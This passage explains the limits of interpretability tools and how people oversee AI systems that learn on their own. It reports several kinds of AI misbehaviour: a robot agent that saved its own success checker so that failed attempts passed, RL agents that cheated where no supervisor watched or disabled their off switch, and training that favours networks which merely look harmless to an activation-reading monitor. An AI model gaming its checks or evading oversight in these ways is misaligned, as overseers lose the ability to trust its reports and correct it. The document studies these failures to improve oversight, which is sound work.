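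This is because autoencoders are trained to reduce average error, and a rare direction contributes little to that average. If two directions are equally strong when they appear, one that appears in 5% of activations contributes 5,000 times as much as one that appears in 0.001%. Knowledge about power grids would probably be rare, because few of the program's tasks would require it.

The researchers made the autoencoders' task easier by giving them the correct number of directions and the correct average number active at once, neither of which is known for a real system. But the artificial directions were random, and a real network may arrange its concepts in a way that is easier to recover. The type of autoencoder also made a large difference. When every direction was equally common, one type found 99.9% of them and another found three out of 3,200.

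An auditor can make rare knowledge appear more often by setting tasks that require it, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. The auditor can also estimate how strong the evidence from a clean result is by running the same search on models with planted knowledge. If the auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the program has the knowledge, and the search never raises a false alarm, then how far a clean result should lower that estimate depends on how often the search finds knowledge that is present.

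| How often the search finds planted knowledge | Chance that the program has the knowledge, after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 95% | 1% |

A weak search that finds nothing therefore provides almost no evidence that the knowledge is absent. Even the last row holds only if the search finds self-taught knowledge as often as planted knowledge, which nobody has shown.

### Several explanations can fit the same network

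When an auditor does find something, a different explanation may fit the evidence equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two combinations that should give 1.

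Some researchers explain a network by first finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then working out what each unit in it does. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. These had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that match its steps and still match when someone changes the units' values. The team tried this with two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

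The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, gives a simpler example of how this happens. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B. Both units copy X, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher could explain the output by A alone, by B alone, or by both.

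| Explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, but someone sets A to 1 | X = 0, but someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the network's normal behaviour. Preferring the simplest doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and both wrong. An auditor who reported only A would expect the behaviour to stop when someone disabled A, but B would keep it going. Changing the units one at a time identifies the right explanation here, but in a large network, a backup route may operate only in some situations, and nobody knows in advance which changes would expose it.

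The choice between A alone and B alone matters because the two explanations agree only until someone changes a unit. An auditor could use either if they were equivalent in the way that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are. Méloux and colleagues point out that these formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Unless an auditor has a test that separates the remaining explanations, an honest report should list them all.

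The XOR networks are tiny, and the researchers accept that large language models may behave differently. They also examined a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still far smaller than a language model, but given this result, anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size needs to provide evidence.

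### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar results for neural networks with random weights. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then fitted the same probes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained model did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. When the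 probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the trained model did significantly better only at the middle layers.

Probes can succeed even on random networks because these networks preserve a lot of information about their input. Each word is assigned an arbitrary list of numbers, and traces of that list survive from layer to layer. A probe can learn that the traces of "awful" go with bad reviews, although the network has learned nothing about films. The probe really does detect bad reviews, but its success is not due to the network's training.

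The critique proposes a simple significance test, in which B is the number of random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

#### Autoencoders and random weights

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of those models. A language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. In many cases, features from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

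Most features in the random models responded to one or a few words, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. An auditor who looked only at the average score would miss this difference.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from random starting points, and trained the rest normally. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well people or software could interpret their features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to a model's behaviour. In the version with limited movement, however, a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, so some real learning was possible.

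#### Controls for a self-taught system

These results do not invalidate every finding. Heap and colleagues mention a study of chess-playing language models in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that text is a special case because many of its concepts are rare and correspond closely to particular words. A chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, is not tied to any single piece or square.

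The critique recommends several controls besides fully random weights. An auditor can randomise only part of the network, shuffle the labels, or compare the system with a partly trained checkpoint. The last control is convenient when the developer of a self-directed learning system has saved its checkpoints. In McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, probes for Stockfish's evaluation worked much better on later checkpoints than on early ones, so the result cannot come from the network's design alone.

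### Concepts that are not single directions

Most of the methods described so far look for concepts as directions in activation space. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found representations that do not take this form. In two language models, the activations for the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Their experiments also indicated that models use such circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

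One direction is not enough if a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, Monday scores 1 along the direction from the centre towards Monday. Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so an auditor can't tell them apart using that direction alone. Erasing the direction would not remove the model's knowledge of the days, because Tuesday and Sunday would still differ along a second direction at right angles to the first. An auditor has to find both directions and treat them together.

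Some representations are hard to capture with a single probe. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a study of how language models represent probability distributions, found that the direction a probe needed to use rotated as the distribution's mean changed. A probe fitted at one mean would gradually fail as the mean moved away from that value.

#### What a shape means

Correctly identifying the shape of a representation does not establish what it means. Engels and colleagues reported that the circle of weekdays reflects continuous time, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states.

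Researchers moved activations in equal steps around the circle that represents the days of the week in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Activations from ordinary text clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. A phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as a time of day did.

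The team also asked the model to predict an hour, such as when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represented the time of day there instead. An auditor who relied on the circle could create activations that never occur in practice and then misinterpret the model's response.

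#### Why more flexible tools do not solve the problem

According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the claim that language models encode every feature as a direction is "almost certainly false", although directions approximate many features well. However, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a network that stores features as directions can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons. Directions could therefore account for much of what a model encodes, even if not all of it.

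An auditor who looks for concepts of any shape risks finding an algorithm that the network does not follow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test that uses activation patching, or copying values between runs, to check whether a network follows a given algorithm. Before the test, researchers choose a mathematical map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. If the map can take any form, under fairly weak conditions it can match any network to any algorithm. With a flexible map, language models with random weights scored 100% on this test for the task about Mary and John, even though they could not do the task.

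An auditor may miss what the network represents if the map is simple, and can find things that aren't there if it is flexible. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simple and flexible maps. However, they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on. An auditor could therefore report the simplest map that works and compare it with the simplest one that works on an untrained copy of the network.

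### Asking a system what it knows

An auditor may want to ask a system a question and get the answer that the system represents as true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train anything to give that answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what will happen after each possible action, and people judge the outcome from a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system could represent the theft in its activations while the people saw nothing wrong.

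Suppose the developers train a second model, called a reporter, to read the system's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases.

| Case | Camera shows a diamond | Reporter that says what the system knows | Reporter that says what a person would believe |
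|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft | No | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a picture | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label the first two rows correctly, so both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the third row, which people would label wrongly. If that row were in the training data with the label "yes", training would penalise the honest reporter.

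Better investigation helps up to a point. People could install more cameras or get help from other AI systems, and then label some thefts they used to miss, but there may always be a more sophisticated theft that they would still miss. Choosing the simpler reporter doesn't guarantee honesty either. An honest reporter has to translate the system's concepts into human ones, and this translation gets more complicated the more alien those concepts are, so a reporter that predicts what a person would say could be simpler.

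The problem applies readily to self-taught systems. If developers trained a reporter for a chess program on positions that grandmasters had judged, it might learn to report what the program has learned or to predict what a grandmaster would think. The two would differ in exactly the positions where the program has learned more than people have. Activation oracles have the same problem because they are also trained on questions with known answers. Using a reporter's answers to train the system can also make the reporter unreliable.

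The argument shows that training could produce the wrong reporter, not that it usually would. The three researchers deliberately looked for a method that would work in the worst case. A developer might accept a method that usually works, but would then need evidence that it works in the cases people can't check.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, researchers can try to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a direction that follows the logic of truth, so that if it classifies a statement as true, it classifies the opposite statement as false.

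They turned each question into a pair, one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They recorded the activations for both and removed the average difference between the two groups, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "yes". The probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training reduced

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 would give the same total, so the method finds two opposite groups of answers without identifying which is true.

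On a range of question sets, the probes were somewhat more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the models answer incorrectly. This was encouraging because the probes were trained without labels showing which answers were correct.

#### Other things that look like truth

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the method does not pick out knowledge in particular. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Imagine a probe that gives these probabilities:

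| Question | p(yes) | p(no) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "banana" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not contain "banana" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe gets a perfect score without representing anything about the right answer. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, the probe often learned to detect which word was there. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could learn to detect that opinion.

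The second result resembles the diamond problem. A person's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth, so passing a consistency test does not show whether a probe has found the system's knowledge or the system's prediction of what someone else believes. Burns and colleagues' results still show that the method can find correct answers when they are prominent enough in the activations. The criticism is that an auditor without labels cannot know when this has happened.

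#### Where this leaves the problem

Research since then has made progress on easier versions of the problem, where people knew the correct answers and could check the results. Probes trained with human labels can often separate true statements from false ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* lists truthfulness among the features that researchers have repeatedly found as directions and used to change behaviour. In the experiments on models with planted secrets, auditors could often recover knowledge that a model wouldn't state.

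A closer imitation would train a reporter on questions that beginners can answer and test it on questions that only experts can. In chess, a developer could train the reporter on positions that amateurs understand and use a strong engine to mark its answers on the rest. If the reporter repeated the amateurs' mistakes, it would have learned the wrong thing. If it didn't, that would be some evidence for trusting it a little beyond what experts know, but the evidence would weaken as the questions moved further from what people can check.

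### Strong play without a basic concept

A system can be superhuman in its field and still lack some of the field's basic concepts. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Their program won almost every game against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat their program.

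In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacking program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human players learned to win the same way, and other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

Judging whether a group of stones is in danger is one of the first skills a Go beginner learns. KataGo did this extremely well in ordinary games, but what it had learned did not extend to groups that form a ring. Such groups seldom arise when a strong program plays itself, so self-play did little to correct the mistake.

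Before anyone knew about the attack on KataGo, a probe for "this group is in danger" could have been accurate on positions from normal games and passed a causal test. KataGo would still have had only a rule that agrees with the concept in familiar positions, and examining those positions could not have shown where the rule and the concept differ.

The attack on KataGo worked because another program searched for unusual positions. Interpretability could help explain such a failure afterwards, or suggest where to search for the next one. It is less clear how much to conclude from a single failure. People also have blind spots in concepts they understand, and KataGo did play well in nearly all other positions. But a developer cannot use a system's general strength as evidence that it has a particular concept, especially one that its own training rarely tested.

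### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter because they want different things from interpretability. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of how a network works, from "pragmatic" interpretability, for which a partial account is enough if it helps with a particular safety task.

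Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. This view suits the ambitious programme, and if it is right, there is a fact about how well any proposed explanation fits. They acknowledge that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

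The XOR results are a problem for this view. If tens of thousands of explanations pass every test, researchers need some further reason to say that the network contains any particular one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who wants to find a true explanation must first show that the evidence could single it out. The paper does not claim that no true explanation exists.

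Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability findings by the decisions they lead to, and think the field often falls short of that standard. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments that change a model's activations. Makelov and colleagues warned that such a change can switch on a dormant pathway that normally plays no part in the behaviour. The experiment then appears to reveal how the model works when it has actually made the model work differently. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls what the model does. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to change the behaviour, but not for an auditor who has to say why the model behaved that way before anyone intervened.

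If a tool helps on a benchmark, a randomised version might help just as much, as Korznikov and colleagues found for autoencoders. Pragmatic researchers, who judge tools by their usefulness, therefore need the same controls as researchers with more ambitious aims.

The case for going beyond useful tools is clearest when a developer claims that something is absent from a system. Orgad and colleagues emphasize practical results, but they ask whether anyone can credibly say that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. A tool that reads only part of a system gives the developer a reason to act if it finds deception, but if it finds nothing, the developer still has to ask how much of the system it could read.

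## Dividing oversight between automated checks and people

An interpretability tool that reads only part of a system can still help decide which of the system's changes a person should look at. Reviewers have to be selective because AI systems already produce more changes than people can easily check. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. A self-directed learning system that revised its own weights, memory or tools all day would create the same problem for its auditors.

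### Four jobs for people

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, distinguishes four jobs that people do while such a system learns. A person may take over to prevent harm, correct an action so that the system learns from it, audit an outcome, or approve a change. The survey recommends recording these jobs separately. Otherwise, a developer could count the same intervention as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence that the robot works alone.

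Luo and colleagues think human attention is most useful where software has no safe fallback or no trustworthy evidence. Examples are the moment before an irreversible movement, an unfamiliar situation, conflicting measures of success, and a proposal to change a safety component. The table applies this to interpretability findings.

| Job | What an interpretability finding can add | What software may decide alone | What should go to a person |
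|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Early warning, such as a probe that detects a dangerous state before the system acts | Pausing, or switching to a tested safe routine | Situations with no safe routine, and restarting after a serious alarm |
| Correcting | A hypothesis about what the system misunderstood | Reusing a correction that people have already given for the same mistake | The lesson for a new kind of mistake |
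| Auditing | A reason to doubt a good score, such as a rise in a feature linked to cheating | Outcomes that an exact test can settle | Outcomes with no exact test, or where the score and the internal evidence disagree |
| Approving | A comparison of the activations before and after the change | Rejecting changes that fail a fixed test, and accepting small, reversible ones that pass | Changes to the reward, the evaluator or the safety limits, and anything irreversible |

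A person can take over from a system without shutting it down. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while children pass, steer it herself, or make it turn earlier than usual to avoid a tree. The car then resumes parking itself. Software can usually pause a training run without human approval, but stopping a car on a motorway could cause an accident, so developers have to decide in advance what a safe pause is for each system.

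The timing of a human takeover also matters. Luo and colleagues note that a late takeover may save the object a robot is holding but not prevent a dangerous contact, while constant early takeovers teach the robot little about its limits. Internal readings could give people more time to intervene, as the J-lens might have done when Claude Opus 4.6 invented a software bug.

A system can learn the wrong lesson from a person's correction if its records don't show who was in control. Suppose a robot's grip starts to slip and a person completes the lift. If training credits the whole attempt with success, it reinforces the bad grip. Luo and colleagues' method, TORL-VLA, avoids this by never crediting the robot's earlier actions with a success that came after a takeover.

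Audits need evidence that the system cannot alter. In one simulated run described in the survey, a robot agent saved its own program for checking whether it had succeeded. The program passed 699 later attempts, 91% of which had actually failed, and the run ended with a success rate of 4.6%. Two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

Software can handle many approvals well. In one set of experiments, accepting every change that an AI agent proposed to a robot's software made the robot worse within a few rounds. Accepting only changes that beat the current version raised its success rate on simulated tasks from 51% to 67%. But the average can stay high even when the robot loses a particular skill, so Luo and colleagues recommend also checking each task separately. They also say that the component proposing changes must not be able to weaken the rule for accepting them.

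### A worked example of triage

Suppose a system makes 10,000 updates a day, of which 10 are harmful. An automated check, such as a probe, catches 90% of the harmful updates and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. People have time to read 100 of the flagged updates, which they choose at random.

| Updates per day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
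| Flagged and read | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Flagged but not read | 5 | 104 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |

Although the check catches nine of the ten harmful updates, people find only about four because they read fewer than half of the flags. Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. With a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, there would be about 99 flags, and people could read them all and find the nine harmful updates. If the check instead caught all ten but raised as many false alarms as it does now, people would find about five.

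A second check that describes activations in text could reduce the false alarms. It takes too much compute to run on 10,000 updates a day but might be practical for the 209 flagged ones. If it kept 90% of the harmful updates and 20% of the harmless ones, about 48 would remain, and people could read them all and find the eight that are harmful. This assumes the second check is as accurate on flagged updates as on others, but the harmless updates that a probe flagged may be harder than average to classify.

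The developer also has to decide what happens to the 109 flagged updates that nobody reads each day. If software accepts them, about five harmful updates take effect every day. If it holds them for later, the queue grows to more than 6,500 in 60 days. If it rejects them, the system loses about 1% of its harmless updates, which may be acceptable if the system can easily learn the same things again. Software can make that decision alone, as long as a person has set the rule and someone checks what the system is failing to learn.

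#### Sampling what the check did not flag

Reading flagged updates cannot reveal what the check misses, so people should also read some that it did not flag. Suppose they read another 50 of these a day, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful in 60 days. That makes 3,000 clean updates. If a share p of unflagged updates were harmful, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. The check could therefore still be missing about 10 harmful updates among the 9,791 it leaves unflagged each day.

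In this example, the automated check actually misses one harmful update a day, and the sample would contain no harmful updates about 74% of the time. If the check missed five a day, the sample would still contain none about 22% of the time. To bring the upper limit on misses down to one a day, people would have to read more than 29,000 unflagged updates without finding a harmful one. Reading 50 a day, they would need over a year and a half, and the system would have changed by then.

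People might find more by reading updates that scored just below the alarm threshold or caused unusual changes in the activations. The calculation above does not apply to updates chosen this way, so people should still choose part of the sample at random.

### Feeding a person's ruling back into the system

A person's decision about an update can also change how software handles similar updates. It can add a new label for the automated check, set a new alarm threshold, or limit the component that controls what the system learns (System M in Dupoux and colleagues' design).

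The simplest way to use a reviewer's decision is as a label. If a reviewer decides that a flagged memory entry is harmless, the developer can add it to the examples used to refit the probe. But if people label only flagged updates, the new probe is never trained on the harmful ones that the old probe missed. Luo and colleagues warn that an evaluator refitted to examples it selected can keep missing the same kinds of cases, and that one refitted only to recent failures can stop recognising older ones. The training examples should therefore include a random sample of unflagged updates and a fixed set of older cases.

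Before changing a threshold, someone should test the new value on past cases. Herrmann describes a factory operator who receives a warning that a pump needs replacing because its pressure is fluctuating. She doubts the warning and raises the amount of fluctuation the system tolerates. She can then look up earlier warnings that proved correct and check whether the system would still have given them. An auditor can do the same with a probe. If a higher threshold halves the false alarms but makes the probe miss one in nine known harmful updates, a person has to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

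A limit on the learning controller affects what the system learns from in the future. For example, a reviewer might find that a program that sets its own coding tasks has started to write tasks that reward tampering with tests. The reviewer could ban such tasks or cap their share of training until someone has investigated. The controller should not be able to edit this limit.

All three kinds of ruling can be wrong, and a permanent change based on a single case could do more harm than the original update. Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which ends after a set time or event, from a reconfiguration, which lasts. A developer could make each new limit temporary and require more evidence before extending it.

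Changing a check in the middle of training also makes the results hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping it fixed during each round, testing it against new outcomes, revising it if necessary, and then relabelling the stored data with the new version. Each label should include the version of the check that produced it.

Anthropic has made this kind of change to its audits. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of serious misbehaviour that it studied after a series of cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour, including a security exercise that the model cannot solve without exceeding its permitted limits. The company still has difficulty identifying the most worrying behaviour before release, and a test based on a past failure may not reveal a different one.

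#### Automated researchers

Software can also do part of the repair work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a study in which Claude acted as an automated researcher and tried to correct ten alignment failures in language models. The failures included deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. For each failure, Claude found a fix that improved the target score without making the model less capable.

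The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each fix closed. For example, a fix that raised a model's honesty from 60% of cases to 94% would close 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. Anthropic's full write-up describes the human entries as ideas from experienced researchers, whereas the automated researchers improved theirs through repeated testing. Some of the difference may therefore come from the number of attempts.

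Repeated testing can produce a fix that works only on the test. The best fixes also worked on tests that the researchers had withheld from Claude, in Petri's simulated conversations, and on models more than four times larger. This is good evidence that they did more than raise the score on one test.

People still have to decide which behaviours count as failures, keep some tests out of the automated researchers' reach, and approve the resulting fix. Since these tests measure behaviour, an auditor could learn more by comparing the model's activations before and after the fix. Software can help with that comparison, but auditing agents miss too many planted behaviours for a developer to rely on them alone.

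### How interruptions can bias learning

When a person takes over from a system, this changes the experience it learns from. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a robot that can stay in a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent walking, going outside earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

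An agent might also learn to disable its off switch if interruptions reduce its reward, or to provoke interruptions if they increase it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's choices. In a situation s, the probability that the agent takes action a becomes

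θₜI(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θₜI(s)) π(a|s)

where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one imposed during an interruption, such as "stop moving". I(s) is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, from 0 to 1. The factor θₜ starts below 1 and rises towards it, so early interruptions sometimes fail to take effect. If they always succeeded, the agent might never learn what would have happened without them.

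#### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether interruptions bias the agent depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of values, Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the method moves the relevant value towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the agent does something else. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

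Suppose the robot has just gone outside, which earns no immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. Carrying a box is worth 1, and having to go back inside is worth 0.

| Method | Target if nobody interrupts | Target if someone interrupts | Average | Compared with 0.6 for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Goes outside |
| Sarsa | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Stays inside |
| Safe Sarsa | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Goes outside |

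Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, calculates the target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. Once the agent has stopped exploring at random, that action is to carry the box.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa applies in the limit, after the agent has tried every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions can still affect what it does before then. The proof also requires a finite number of situations, all of which the agent can keep returning to. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward, and they leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe as easily. That question matters for language models because training them by reward usually adjusts the policy directly. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized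 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias. If software always rejected the flagged updates in the triage example, it could introduce a bias too, because the system might learn less about whatever subjects caused the false alarms.

#### When the supervisor reads activations

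In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this analysis to other kinds of supervision. In one experiment, an agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could cheat in either. Reality offered higher rewards, but if the agent chose it, a supervisor first simulated what the agent would do. If the simulated agent cheated, the supervisor stopped the real task and the agent received a penalty. Each learning method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

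- Agents trained with Q-learning or a version of Safe Sarsa chose reality and tried to cheat in both places, so the supervisor always caught them.
- Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody was supervising, and cheated there.
- Agents trained with an evolution strategy, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward, behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in reality.

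Langlois and Everitt say the first outcome is arguably the best for the supervisor because the agents' cheating was obvious, even though those agents earned the least.

The framework also covers a supervisor who reads a network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. A method that searches for the highest reward under this supervision favors networks that look harmless. An auditor therefore needs to know how the system learns and whether audit decisions affect its reward.

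Ignoring interventions has a drawback. In another experiment, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents using the methods that left an off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored the drink's effect on their later actions. Agents using the methods that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch.

### How people supervise agents in practice

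Evidence from software development suggests that the triage example was optimistic in assuming that people recognise every harmful update they read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents for professional programming. Most were experienced, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervision before an agent started work. They listed forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and divided the job into small tasks. They rarely watched agents work, although an unusually long run sometimes alerted them to a problem. Two said that redirecting an agent mid-task was unreliable, and one of them usually stopped the agent and started again with a new prompt.

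Developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. This was hard because they had not written it and there was so much of it. Whenever an agent fixed a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. To save time, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
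- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could check everything the agents did. The study shows which habits exist but doesn't measure how many mistakes they let through. The interviews date from July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents have become more capable since then, and an Anthropic analysis reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

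People tend to trust an agent on subjects they don't know well. This is especially worrying when they audit self-directed learning systems, which may learn concepts that no reviewer knows. Interpretability tools could encourage the same misplaced trust. A reviewer might miss an invented detail while skimming a fluent description of an activation, or be reassured when two tools agree even though both have the same fault.

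People can also trust a system too little. Herrmann warns that constant suspicion wastes effort and makes people and AI less effective together. In the triage example, 96 of the 100 flagged updates that people read are harmless, so reviewers might start to dismiss flags carelessly. A developer can measure how often reviewers miss harmful updates by secretly adding known examples to the queue. If reviewers recognised only three in four harmful updates, they would find about three a day instead of four.

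### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it operates. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

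- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

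Interpretability could help with the first three abilities, though the article does not require anyone to inspect activations. The article covers only high-risk uses, so it would probably apply to a program that taught itself to rank job applicants, but normally not to one that taught itself chess.

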